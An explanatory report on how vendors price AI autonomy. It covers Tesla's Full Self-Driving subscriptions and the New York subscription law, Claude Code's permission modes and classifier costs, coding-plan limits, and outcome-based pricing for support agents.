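# Paid tiers of AI autonomy and their effect on safety incentives

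## What it means to sell autonomy

Paid tiers of AI autonomy are plans, options and settings that earn a vendor more money when a customer lets an AI system act with less human supervision. They appear in driving assistants, coding agents (programs that write, run and change software on a user's instructions) and enterprise agents that handle work such as customer queries. Human supervision is one of the main protections against these systems' mistakes, so it matters whether earning more from reduced supervision makes vendors more or less careful.

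What the customer gets varies by product. A Tesla owner can subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) from the car's touchscreen. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* gives the price as $99 a month and describes the product as assisted driving "under your active supervision". In late November 2026, Anthropic included its coding agent, Claude Code, in every paid plan but not in the free one. AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026) lists the individual plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. A developer who uses Claude Code also chooses a permission mode, which has no separate price and determines which actions the agent may take without asking.

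There are at least three things these two people might have bought. The first is a useful capability that their car or computer did not have before. The second is time free from supervision. The third is the vendor's acceptance of the risk, so that the vendor pays when the system gets something wrong.

A driver who buys Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* gets capability and very little else. Tesla notes that the feature "does not make the vehicle autonomous", and the driver has to watch the road for the whole trip. A developer using an AI agent gets capability with the plan and free time from the permission mode, but still bears the risk. Anthropic warns that the mode in which a second model checks the agent's actions "does not guarantee safety", and advises against relying on it instead of human review for sensitive operations.

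A vendor can relieve buyers of all supervision and still leave them with some of the financial risk. In November 2026 Tesla began offering selected customers the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel. *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) reports that the car comes with a mandatory $299-a-month "autonomy subscription", but owners must find their own insurance, and nobody outside the company knows how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash.

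### Autonomy is a setting, capability is a skill

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving or watching each step. Capability is how well it performs, and on how wide a range of tasks. One can increase without the other, but people conflate them because they tend to increase together.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate "without user involvement". To illustrate this, the paper describes five versions of an agent that use the same model, tools and computer and receive the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The versions differ only in the role left to the user.

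| User's role | What the user does | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and runs the work, calling on the agent for help | Suggests searches, summarises pages on request, completes code |
| Collaborator | Shares the tasks, edits the agent's work, takes over at will | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads sources while the user analyses data |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly | Plans and does most of the work, asking which literature to pursue |
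| Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Picks its own datasets, asks for a missing access key, confirms the format |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off switch | Delivers the finished report with no further contact |

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, treats autonomy as a "capacity to operate without external guidance". A capacity belongs to the system and grows with its skill. Treating autonomy as a design setting is more useful for discussing prices, since a vendor can charge for a setting.

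Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with a browser and a dozen other tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. OpenAI builds much the same distinction into its coding agent, Codex. Its *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically access, and a separate approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask.

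Users make these choices through permission modes. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A looser mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking. A still looser mode uses the second model, an automated check that reviews actions in the user's place and blocks risky ones. The loosest mode turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks. This one product covers much of the range from users who approve nearly every action to users who mostly read the logs, which suggests that autonomy depends on product settings as well as on how capable the model is.

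Less supervision does not always mean more danger. Claude Code has a mode that never interrupts the user because it refuses every action that would otherwise need approval. Codex can run without approval prompts in a read-only sandbox, where it is unsupervised but cannot change files. Codex users can also send approval requests to a reviewer model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox limits stay the same, but the model replaces the human in answering the agent's requests to exceed them. Whether this is as safe as human review depends on how good the reviewer model is and how carefully the human was reading the requests.

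Still, the design argument has limits, as Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy shows. They would start an agent on test tasks with no human help, then add a little more user involvement each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed would determine its autonomy level. But a better model with the same approval settings would need less help and be rated more autonomous, so the measurement also reflects capability. Capability matters in the market too. The vendor chooses the autonomy setting, but its value to customers depends largely on capability, because they have little reason to pay for an agent to work alone if it often needs help.

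### What the driver must do

Cars have an older scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced its levels of driving automation in 2014. They run from 0 (warnings and momentary help) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere), and Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for pricing. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a group that teaches the public about self-driving technology, sets out what the human has to do at each:

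- **Level 2, supervised driving.** The car steers and also controls its speed. The person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it.
- **Level 3, eyes-off driving.** The car drives under limited conditions, for example in a traffic jam. The person is not driving, even in the driver's seat, but must take over when the car requests it.
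- **Level 4.** The car drives under limited conditions and will not require anyone to take over. A local driverless taxi is the usual example, and it may have no pedals or steering wheel.

The large step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 3 and above, the system performs the complete driving task, including watching the road, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

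The SAE scale of driving automation ranks cars by how much they rely on a human driver, not by how well they drive. Tesla describes its supervised system as working on any type of roadway, but the system belongs at Level 2 because a person has to watch it. A system that can drive only in slow motorway queues belongs at Level 3 if the driver may look away, so it has more autonomy even though it can do far less.

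The Level 2 driver has no good counterpart among Feng and colleagues' five roles. A Level 3 driver resembles the approver, who can do other things until the system prompts them, and a Level 4 passenger is close to an observer. The Level 2 driver does not plan the manoeuvres or approve them one by one, yet has to notice an error unprompted, perhaps within a second or two. A coding agent that reaches a doubtful step can wait an hour for an answer, but a car at motorway speed cannot, so the driver, who has little else to do, has to do all the noticing.

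Buyers may also be wrong about which arrangement they have. Lassiter and Bent cite Shome and colleagues (2026), who found that people using software agents were unsure of their role and that some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A buyer with that misunderstanding could pay for capability but act as if they had paid for free time.

### Ways of charging

The oldest form is the one-time purchase. Nedelea (2024) reported in *Tesla Drops Full Self-Driving Price From $12,000 To $8,000* that in April 2024 a buyer could add the supervised system to a new car for $8,000 or rent it for $99 a month. The purchase price equaled almost seven years of rent. With a one-time purchase, the vendor is paid at the start, whether or not the software later improves.

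A vendor that sells a subscription has to keep the customer, and how much pressure this puts on the vendor depends on what the customer loses by leaving. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) points out that an owner who cancels the $99 plan can still drive the car by hand. A Cybercab has no controls for a person, so it will not move if its owner cancels.

More expensive plans bundle many features, which may or may not include more autonomy. On Anthropic's individual plans, the paid tiers differ mainly in how much usage they allow. Max allows five times Pro's usage, and Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly usage. The permission modes do not get looser as the price goes up.

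Usage-based pricing charges for tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), credits or computing time, so the vendor earns money even when an attempt fails. Outcome-based pricing charges only when the agent completes a defined result, such as a resolved customer query, so the vendor absorbs the cost of failed attempts. This may well be the better incentive, but its effect depends heavily on who decides whether a query counts as resolved.

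Any of these can carry an autonomy premium, the extra revenue a vendor earns because the buyer gets more autonomy. The Cybercab subscription charges for autonomy directly, since the customer pays a stated sum for the car to drive itself. With coding agents the charge is more often indirect. The loose permission mode is free to switch on, but an agent that does not stop for approval works for more of each hour, and a person who is not answering prompts can run several agents at once.

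A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent consumes *r* tokens per hour of actual work, spends a share *w* of each hour waiting for a human, and is one of *n* agents that the same person runs together. Then

usage per hour = *n* × *r* × (1 − *w*).

If *r* is the usage of one agent that never waits, an agent that waits half the time uses 0.5*r*. Three agents that each wait 5% of the time use 2.85*r* in total, or 5.7 times as much. These figures are invented, and real ones will vary with the work. In this example, a vendor with usage-based pricing would earn 5.7 times as much from the customer without charging separately for autonomy.

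On a flat monthly plan, by contrast, extra use below the plan's limit uses the vendor's computing power but brings in no extra revenue. The vendor earns more only when the customer hits the limit and moves to a bigger plan or buys credits. So a vendor might gain from one customer's unattended agents and lose on another's, purely because the two customers signed different contracts.

Customers can also pay for the second model that acts as a substitute supervisor. Anthropic counts this model's separate checks towards token usage on enterprise plans and API accounts, but not checks that its servers run as part of ordinary model requests. OpenAI says automatic review can also add to Codex usage.

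Indirect premiums are hard to measure. A customer whose usage triples after loosening the permission mode may also have moved to a better model or taken on bigger projects, and a vendor's accounts don't show how much each change contributed. A direct charge can at least be observed, although the $299 for a Cybercab also covers maintenance and towing.

Whether the premium makes these systems safer or more dangerous turns on four disputed questions:

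1. **Release speed.** Does the prospect of the extra revenue bring autonomy to market before there is good evidence that it works, or do buyers and regulators hold it back until there is?
2. **Liability.** When a system acts unsupervised and causes harm, how much of the cost reaches the vendor that charged for the autonomy?
3. **Supervision.** Do people who have paid for autonomy watch less closely than their tier requires?
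4. **Safety spending.** Does the money pay for testing, monitoring and better checks, or does it go elsewhere?

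## What drivers pay for automation

The extra amount people pay for autonomy is easiest to see in cars, because carmakers price the driving software separately. Tesla, which has the longest record of doing this, has sold Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for a single payment and by monthly subscription, and has stopped including a simpler system with every car at no extra charge. Drivers still had to watch the road after each of these changes.

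### Tesla's prices

The one-time price of Tesla's FSD peaked at $15,000, according to *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026). By April 2024, Tesla had cut it to $8,000 and halved the monthly price from $199 to $99. At today's monthly rate, $15,000 would pay for more than twelve years of the subscription.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the price of the supervised system will rise as it becomes more capable. So far the price has fallen while Tesla kept releasing new versions, so it has been a poor guide to how good the software was. Tesla may have found that too few people would pay $15,000.

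In January 2026 Tesla changed the terms in two ways. The first was to end outright sales of FSD, so new customers can now only subscribe. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) reports that Musk announced this on 14 January, with effect after 14 February, and gave no reason, although his pay depends partly on the number of active subscriptions.

A subscription takes almost seven years to cost more than the old $8,000 purchase price. Unlike people who bought the system outright, subscribers are not protected from later price rises. Tesla notes on its subscription page that the price and available features may change. If Musk raises the price, the increase can apply to all existing subscribers.

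The second change was to the free tier. New Teslas used to come with Autopilot, which consisted of Autosteer to keep the car in its lane and traffic-aware cruise control to maintain its speed and distance from the car ahead. Notebookcheck's *Tesla drops FSD price to $49/month as Autopilot demise compensation* reports that Tesla dropped Autopilot and left buyers with only the cruise control.

In January 2026 Tesla moved its free tier down from Level 2 to Level 1, at which a car steers or controls its speed but does not do both. Buyers had previously got Level 2 at no extra charge and paid only if they wanted a more capable version of it. Level 2 now costs extra, so a driver who only wants help staying in lane on the motorway has to subscribe to the whole of Full Self-Driving.

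The effect on safety could be positive or negative, because some buyers will have gone back to steering for themselves and others will have subscribed to a system that does much more of the driving than Autosteer did.

Tesla also charges customers different prices for the same software. Some owners had already paid for Enhanced Autopilot, a mid-tier package that added automatic lane changes and parking. Notebookcheck reports that Tesla now offers them Full Self-Driving for $49 a month, half the usual rate.

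Musk has said that unsupervised use will cost more than supervised use. In January 2026 Notebookcheck guessed that it would cost $199 a month, below the $299 that Tesla now charges for the Cybercab.

### How many drivers pay

Tesla reported 1.74 million "active FSD subscriptions" in its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2026, up 67% from a year earlier. The name is misleading because Tesla also counts everyone who bought the system outright, as long as the car is still active. It leaves out only free trials. Tesla took this definition from Musk's pay award.

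The quarterly figures come from Lambert and, for the earliest quarter, from Tesla's letter for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Active subscriptions (millions) | Added in the quarter (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 | |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 | 0.26 |

Subscription growth sped up sharply at the start of 2026, and car sales can't explain it. Tesla added 90,000 subscriptions in the third quarter of 2025, when it delivered about 497,000 cars, and 180,000 in the first quarter of 2026, when it delivered only 358,000. Autosteer stopped being free and outright sales ended that quarter, so some people probably subscribed to get lane steering back and others rushed to buy before the deadline. Better software may also have attracted people. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

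The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many people pay monthly for Tesla's FSD. Electrek reported that 70% of the 1.1 million "subscribers" at the end of 2025 had bought the software outright, which leaves about 330,000 monthly payers. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that monthly payers had passed half of the total by October 2026. The total was then about 1.74 million, so at least 870,000 people were paying monthly. These figures imply that the number of monthly payers grew by at least 540,000 in nine months, while the total grew by 640,000.

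Stumpf puts the resulting revenue at about $1.04 billion a year. That is probably somewhat high, since it assumes that everyone pays $99, and Enhanced Autopilot owners on the half-price offer pay less. Even so, drivers pay something like a billion dollars a year for a system that still requires constant supervision.

Tesla also reports its attach rate, the share of buyers who take the paid option. It said that more than 75% of new deliveries in North America included a Full Self-Driving subscription in the third quarter. EVwire quotes Tesla's second-quarter figure as "over 55%".

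Tesla does not define the attach rate, which matters because every new car comes with a free month. Tesla leaves free trials out of its subscription count, but, as Lambert points out, it has not explained how the attach rate treats subscriptions that begin with an introductory offer. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI software, said that people were signing up even though they had the free month. That suggests that many of the sign-ups are not just free trials, but it doesn't show how Tesla counts them.

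Even a carefully defined attach rate would show only how many buyers subscribe at delivery, not how many keep paying. Tesla has not published its churn, the rate at which subscribers cancel, though it says it will share such data in future. Suppose that 75% of buyers subscribe. At a hypothetical cancellation rate of 5% a month, about 41% of buyers would still be paying after a year, compared with about 66% at a rate of 1%.

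The removal of Autosteer also makes the attach rate harder to interpret, because a buyer who subscribes only for motorway lane-keeping counts the same as one who wants to be driven across a city. Neither quarter's figure accurately measures how many people want Full Self-Driving for more than lane-keeping. The removal can't be the main reason for the rise from 55% to 75%, though, because it happened before either quarter began.

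Neither figure measures how much drivers use the system. An owner who paid $15,000 years ago and never switches it on counts as an "active subscription", and so does a commuter who uses it every day. For safety, the miles people drive with the system matter more than the number of people who have it.

### Level of autonomy or range of roads

If carmakers priced their systems by level of autonomy, systems at the same level would cost roughly the same, and the price would jump where the driver's duties end. Ford's BlueCruise, like Tesla's system, is Level 2. It allows hands-free driving on approved stretches of divided highway. Hooke (2026), in *NYS law restricts subscription fees for built-in car features*, gives its price as $49.99 a month or a one-time $2,495.

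| System | Price | What the driver may stop doing | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cruise control | Included with the car | Controlling speed | The driver |
| Ford BlueCruise | $49.99 a month or $2,495 once | Steering and controlling speed on approved highways, hands off the wheel | The driver, who must watch the road |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | $99 a month, or $49 for some earlier buyers | Steering and controlling speed on any type of road | The driver, who must watch the road |
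| Tesla Cybercab | $299 a month, including maintenance and towing | Everything, since the car has no controls | No human driver; the split of liability is not public |

General Motors and Mercedes-Benz sell similar systems, called Super Cruise and MB.Drive Assist Pro. SlashGear's *Lawmakers Are Putting Their Foot Down About Subscription Car Features* (2025) notes that Tesla, Ford and General Motors all charge subscriptions for hands-free driving. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) calls the Mercedes system "Level 2++", a level that does not exist on the SAE scale. The plus signs mean that the car can handle more, but a driver could easily take them to mean that it needs less supervision.

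Price does not follow the SAE level. Tesla has charged $0, $8,000 and $15,000 for Level 2 systems, and Ford charges $2,495 for one.

Prices track the range of roads and manoeuvres a system handles more closely than its automation level. Tesla charges about twice as much a month as Ford for a system that works on city streets as well as highways. Over six years the gap is wider, because Ford still sells its system outright for $2,495, while Tesla subscriptions come to $7,128. Tesla's old line-up followed the same pattern. All three packages were Level 2, but lane-keeping was free, automatic lane changes and parking cost extra, and Full Self-Driving cost more still.

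Two companies' price lists are limited evidence, though. Ford and Tesla also differ in customers, costs and software quality, any of which could explain some of the gap. The comparison within Tesla's line-up is stronger evidence because the maker is the same.

There is some evidence that the price jumps when drivers no longer have to supervise the car. The Cybercab subscription costs $200 a month more than the supervised one, and Musk has said that unsupervised use will cost more. But the Cybercab subscription also covers maintenance and towing, so autonomy accounts for less than the full $200, unless Tesla also charges for some of it in the price of the car. Level 3 systems would have been a better test, because they let the driver look away from the road in an otherwise ordinary car, but carmakers have withdrawn the ones they used to sell.

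Within Level 2, a carmaker seems to earn more by making the system work in more places. City streets are harder than motorways for the software to handle and for the driver to supervise, because they have pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. The carmaker can charge for adding city streets while the driver remains as responsible as on the motorway. Charging for unsupervised driving creates a different incentive, because the company then has to build a system that can do without the driver.

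### New York's exemption for driver assistance

On 23 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law against subscriptions for features already built into a car. Lawmakers exempted driving assistants, so companies can still charge monthly for them in the state.

According to *New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features* (2026), the ban applies when the hardware was in the car at the time the customer bought or leased it and the feature works after activation without ongoing cost to, or support from, the manufacturer, the dealer or another provider. Heated seats are the standard example. BMW tried charging $18 a month for them in 2022 and backed down after customers objected.

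A driving assistant plainly meets the first condition, because its cameras and computer are in the car from the start. Whether it meets the second is arguable. The software would presumably keep steering for some time if the manufacturer stopped supporting it, but manufacturers keep updating it, which costs money. A court might have had to decide how much of that support the feature needs.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in March, excludes "software-dependent driver assistance or driver automation features". Lawmakers later amended the bill but kept this exemption in the version that Hochul signed. The exemption doesn't distinguish between levels of automation, so it covers both lane-keeping and driverless operation.

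This seems inconsistent with how the governor's office presented the law. Its announcement listed hands-free driving, along with heated seats and enhanced navigation, among the features carmakers increasingly charge for. Padeanu notes the conflict in *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has* and concludes that subscriptions tied to software and data are the most likely to survive. Roland Rust, a marketing scholar at the University of Maryland, similarly told Hooke that most car subscriptions are for software, so many may qualify for the separate exemption for services that rely on mobile data.

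Press reports also disagree about when the law takes effect. Hooke and Padeanu give 27 February 2027, the date in the governor's announcement. The binding date is 21 February, because the enacted text sets the start at 90 days after signing.

Without the exemption, the law might have changed how Tesla charges. It defines a subscription as a recurring payment, so carmakers can still sell a feature for a one-time price. Ford could have kept its $2,495 option and dropped the monthly one. Tesla had ended outright sales nine months before the signing, so it would have had to resume them in New York, include the cost in the car's price, or argue that its software needs continuing support.

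Under the exemption, carmakers can still charge subscriptions for automation in New York, but not for heated seats. That could push them further towards automation as a source of recurring revenue, though probably not by much, because New York is only one state and the penalty is at most $250 per point of sale for each violation, about what a BlueCruise subscriber pays in five months. The law does not define "point of sale", so it is unclear how the state will count violations.

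One clause in the law bars carmakers from charging for a software update that repairs a safety defect when federal rules already require them to provide the repair free, so a driver who cancels a subscription is still entitled to those repairs. But many updates make a driving assistant safer without repairing what regulators would call a defect, for example by helping it recognise a cyclist sooner. The clause does not cover those updates, and carmakers can reserve them for people who pay.

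## What buyers of coding and enterprise agents pay for

Tesla charges drivers a listed price for its supervised system, but developers can stop Claude Code from asking for approval by pressing Shift+Tab, at no extra charge. For several weeks in 2026, however, Anthropic offered auto mode, its main hands-off setting, only on some plans, and until August it charged subscribers for the extra tokens that the setting used.

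In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the working folder without a check. Most shell commands and network requests go to a second model, called the classifier, which by default blocks actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to live systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also designed auto mode to discourage the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, so it reduces waiting by more than skipping approval prompts alone would.

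### How auto mode reached each plan

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. It said in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that Enterprise customers and API customers (who pay by the token) would get access within days. A Team administrator had to approve auto mode before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

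Individual subscribers waited longer for auto mode. Max subscribers got it in the week of 13 April, and only with the Opus 4.7 model, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026). Pro subscribers got it in the week of 18 May. From early June, customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in by changing a setting (Anthropic, 2026). General availability followed on 10 July.

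For about eight weeks, auto mode was an autonomy tier, because Team customers could use it while Pro subscribers couldn't, even if they were willing to accept the risk. Price doesn't explain the order of release very well. Team got auto mode before Max, although ChangeRadar's price tracker, *Claude · Anthropic* (2026), recorded a standard Team seat at $25 a month in August and Max at $100. Team may have come first because a Team plan has an administrator who can block the feature for everyone on it.

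The default mode matters more than which modes are available, because many people never change the default. On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that people who had already chosen another default might see one prompt inviting them to switch. Enterprise, API and cloud customers stayed on manual approval for the time being so that their administrators could review the change.

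That exception lasted about six weeks. On 28 September, auto mode became the default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and with every cloud provider (Anthropic changelog, 2026). It was due to become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans in late October.

On 29 September, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for some scripted runs, in which a program starts Claude Code and there may be nobody at the keyboard. It reversed this on 16 October. A scripted run with no chosen mode now starts in Manual mode, and because nobody is there to give approval, Claude Code refuses every action that needs it unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. Organisations on Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, also still start in Manual mode. Any of these customers can switch auto mode on.

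### Who pays for the automated check

Auto mode's classifier uses tokens because it reads part of the conversation before it allows or blocks an action. At launch, Anthropic said only that auto mode "may have a small impact" on token use, cost and speed.

How small the cost is depends on how often the agent triggers a check and how much text the classifier reads. In a hypothetical case, an agent triggers 200 checks a day and each one reads 10,000 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, the price of Anthropic's current mid-range model, Sonnet 5.5, the checks would cost $4 a day. They would cost about 20 cents if the text was already cached, because cached text is twenty times cheaper to read. Anthropic puts average spending in companies at around $13 per developer per active day, so the checks would add about 2% to 31%. This range suggests that "small" was accurate for some customers and doubtful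 for others.

On 7 August Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier on Pro, Max and Team plans. Subscribers on these plans pay a flat fee, so for most of them the charge had presumably meant reaching their usage limit sooner rather than paying extra.

The charge had also made the safer option more expensive. A developer who wanted to work without interruptions could pay for the classifier's check or use Claude Code's loosest mode, which has no classifier and costs nothing extra. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in the loosest mode. Habit and convenience probably explain most of that, and the few cents saved explain very little, but a vendor has no good reason to charge extra for the safer choice and not for the riskier one.

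Anthropic said in August that it planned to drop the charge for Enterprise, API and cloud customers as well, within about a month. As of late November, it had not fully done so, and separate classifier calls on those accounts still counted as token usage.

Claude Code now needs to make a separate classifier call less often. Anthropic can review actions on its own servers as part of the ordinary request to the model, which leaves no classifier call to bill. Enterprise and API customers can get this in terminal sessions from Claude Code version 2.1.278, released slightly before the version that made auto mode their default. An Enterprise developer with up-to-date software therefore probably pays nothing extra for the check, or at least nothing that appears as a separate charge.

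Some customers still pay separately for these checks. Many companies route their developers' traffic through a gateway, a server between them and the model provider, and some gateways remove the request for a review or its result. Server review is also unavailable on some platforms and in some regions. In many of these cases Claude Code goes back to making separate, billable calls, and shows a notice about the charge once it has settled on them for the session. Since 6 November, it no longer switches to separate calls in sessions with telemetry turned off, including those behind gateways. Instead, it asks the user about the action or refuses it, unless the customer has chosen to keep the separate checks.

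OpenAI has not made the same move with Codex, where, as noted earlier, automatic review can add to a customer's usage.

### What a bigger coding plan adds

If the permission mode is free, buyers of the more expensive plans must be paying for something else. The table lists Anthropic's plans, with individual prices from late 2026 and Team and Enterprise prices that ChangeRadar recorded in August.

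| Plan | Price | What the buyer gets in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No access |
| Pro | $20 a month | A basic usage allowance |
| Max | $100 a month | Five times Pro's usage |
| Ultra | $200 a month | Ten times Pro's weekly usage, with no five-hour limit on verified accounts |
| Team, standard seat | $25 a month | An allowance for each seat |
| Team, premium seat | $125 a month | A larger allowance for each seat |
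| Enterprise | $20 a month per seat, plus usage | No allowance; the company pays for every token |

Auto mode is available on every plan that includes Claude Code. The Enterprise plan adds finer control over who may do what, but it does not include a mode that gives the agent more autonomy.

The most interesting difference is the five-hour limit, which caps how much Anthropic's subscribers can use in each five-hour window, in addition to the weekly limit. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that on 30 October Anthropic renamed its $200 plan from Max 20x to Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts. According to 梦瑶's *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* (2026), the "20x" referred to the allowance for a single five-hour window, and the weekly allowance was, and still is, only ten times Pro's.

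A five-hour limit is a bigger problem for someone running an agent overnight than for someone typing requests all afternoon, because an agent started at midnight can use up its allowance by two in the morning and then do nothing until the window resets. The change gave Ultra subscribers no more tokens each week, but their agents can now use those tokens in one long run. This is about as close as Anthropic's subscriptions come to selling autonomy, though the subscriber buys only uninterrupted running time, and the agent still has to pass the same checks. The limit was not a form of supervision, but the forced stops did give people an occasion to look at what the agent had done.

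Claude Code can also run several agents at once as a team, in which copies of the agent divide up a job. Teams are off by default, and a developer turns them on with a setting. Anthropic estimates that teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan their work before doing it. In practice, the allowance again limits use, so a developer who wants to run teams often will need a bigger plan.

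Anthropic has distinguished between attended and unattended work in its prices only for scripted runs. According to Prove AI, after 15 June 2026 each user would get a separate monthly credit for these runs of $20 on Pro, $100 on Max and $200 on the plan now called Ultra. Once the credit ran out, the user would pay API rates or the runs would stop. Work in the terminal or a code editor would still draw on the flat allowance.

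The same task could therefore cost a subscriber extra when a script started it but not when a person did. This was close to charging for the absence of a human, but the match was rough, because a developer who started a session by hand in auto mode and then left it unattended still counted as an interactive user. Prove AI described the rules as they stood at the time of the change, and Anthropic may have altered the credits since.

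Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also charges by quantity and by model. According to a reply in its user forum, under the heading *Why does Auto silently fall back to API usage*, the individual Pro plan includes two pools of usage. One covers Cursor's own Composer model and the "Auto" option, which lets Cursor pick the model and is unrelated to approvals. The other covers models charged at API prices. When the first pool runs out, work draws on the second, and then on paid extra usage if the customer has enabled it. An agent that runs longer uses up the pools sooner, so the effect on revenue is much like that of Claude's allowances.

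Anthropic charges Enterprise customers for each seat and, separately, for every token at API rates. New customers can no longer buy the older Enterprise seats that included a usage allowance, and Anthropic is moving existing customers off them as their contracts come up for renewal.

For these customers, the seat fee is a small part of the bill. Anthropic estimates that companies spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month. With a $20 seat fee added, usage at that level would make up 88% to 93% of the bill. If agents that wait less for approval raised usage by a fifth, Anthropic would earn another $30 to $50 per developer per month, which is more than it charges for the seat.

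### Paying for seats, actions or results

Companies also buy agents for work such as answering customers and finding sales leads. The vendor usually already sells a cheaper product that helps people do this work, and charges for each user, or "seat". An agent that does the work alone threatens that income. In a survey of IT buyers by BCG, a consultancy, 40% named cutting seats as their main way of spending less on software. If a vendor charged only by the seat, its agents would help customers buy less from it.

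BCG says a vendor can charge for computing resources, for each agent as if it were an employee, for each interaction, or for each completed job, or it can take a share of the money the customer makes or saves. BCG advises companies on pricing, so its forecasts about which of these methods will become most common are best treated as starting points for further research. Its accounts of what went wrong for three unnamed early vendors are more useful.

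One vendor of customer-management software first charged a fixed fee per interaction. Customers objected that a short, simple exchange cost as much as a long one, and sales staff had to offer large discounts to close deals. The vendor is moving to charging per action, such as sending a reply or running a workflow. A second vendor sold an automated sales representative and charged for leads generated and emails sent. Its customers' costs rose, but their leads did not improve, and the vendor is now testing a fee for each qualified sales opportunity.

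Charging per action gives vendors an incentive to have their agents take more actions than necessary. An agent that sends three emails where one would do earns the vendor three fees, and if nobody reviews the emails first, nobody notices until the bill arrives. The vendor could still charge for each email if a person had to approve it, but people approve emails slowly, so the vendor will generally earn more without that step.

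The third vendor, which makes customer-service software, charges when its agent resolves a query "without human intervention". Each plan includes some free resolutions, and the customer can cap the number it pays for. This charges for autonomy more directly than anything in Anthropic's plans, because the vendor doesn't earn the fee if a member of staff steps in, even if the answer is the same.

Customers and the vendor have disagreed about what counts as resolved, so the vendor agreed on definitions with its customers and set up an arbitration process. In a separate survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which BCG cites, 47% of buyers said they had trouble defining clear, measurable outcomes. An investor's survey is weak evidence for the exact number, but the disputes suggest that the problem is real.

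### One support query, priced four ways

Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a missing parcel. The shop's agent looks up the order, reads the delivery policy and replies, using 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. On Sonnet 5.5, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, this costs 12 cents. The agent then either resolves the problem or passes it to staff.

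The token prices are current. The fees of 50 cents per conversation and $1 per resolved query are invented for the example.

| What the shop pays for | Vendor's revenue if the agent resolves it alone | Vendor's revenue if a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Staff seats | Unchanged now, lower later if the shop needs fewer staff | Unchanged |
| Tokens | $0.12 | $0.12, plus any tokens used to help the person |
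| Conversations | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Resolved queries | $1.00 | $0 |

Only the last contract directly rewards the vendor for resolving queries without human help. If the shop receives 10,000 queries in a month and the agent resolves 60% of them alone, the vendor earns $6,000 and spends $1,200 on tokens, which leaves $4,800. If the vendor adjusts the agent to hand over fewer queries and it resolves 70%, revenue rises to $7,000. The token bill stays about the same because the agent was already attempting every query, so the vendor keeps about $5,800, or 21% more.

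Those extra 1,000 queries might be ones the agent could always handle but had been too cautious about, or difficult ones where a person would have spotted that the parcel went to an old address. The vendor earns the same either way, provided the queries count as resolved.

Under outcome-based pricing, vendors absorb the cost of failed attempts, but that cost is too small to make them much more careful. In this example, a failure costs the vendor 12 cents and a success brings in $1. On Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, the same attempt costs about 0.6 cents. The vendor has also already paid for the tokens by the time the agent has to decide whether to hand over the query. Handing over brings in nothing, so even a 10% chance that the query will count as resolved is worth more to the vendor than passing it to someone who could certainly deal with it.

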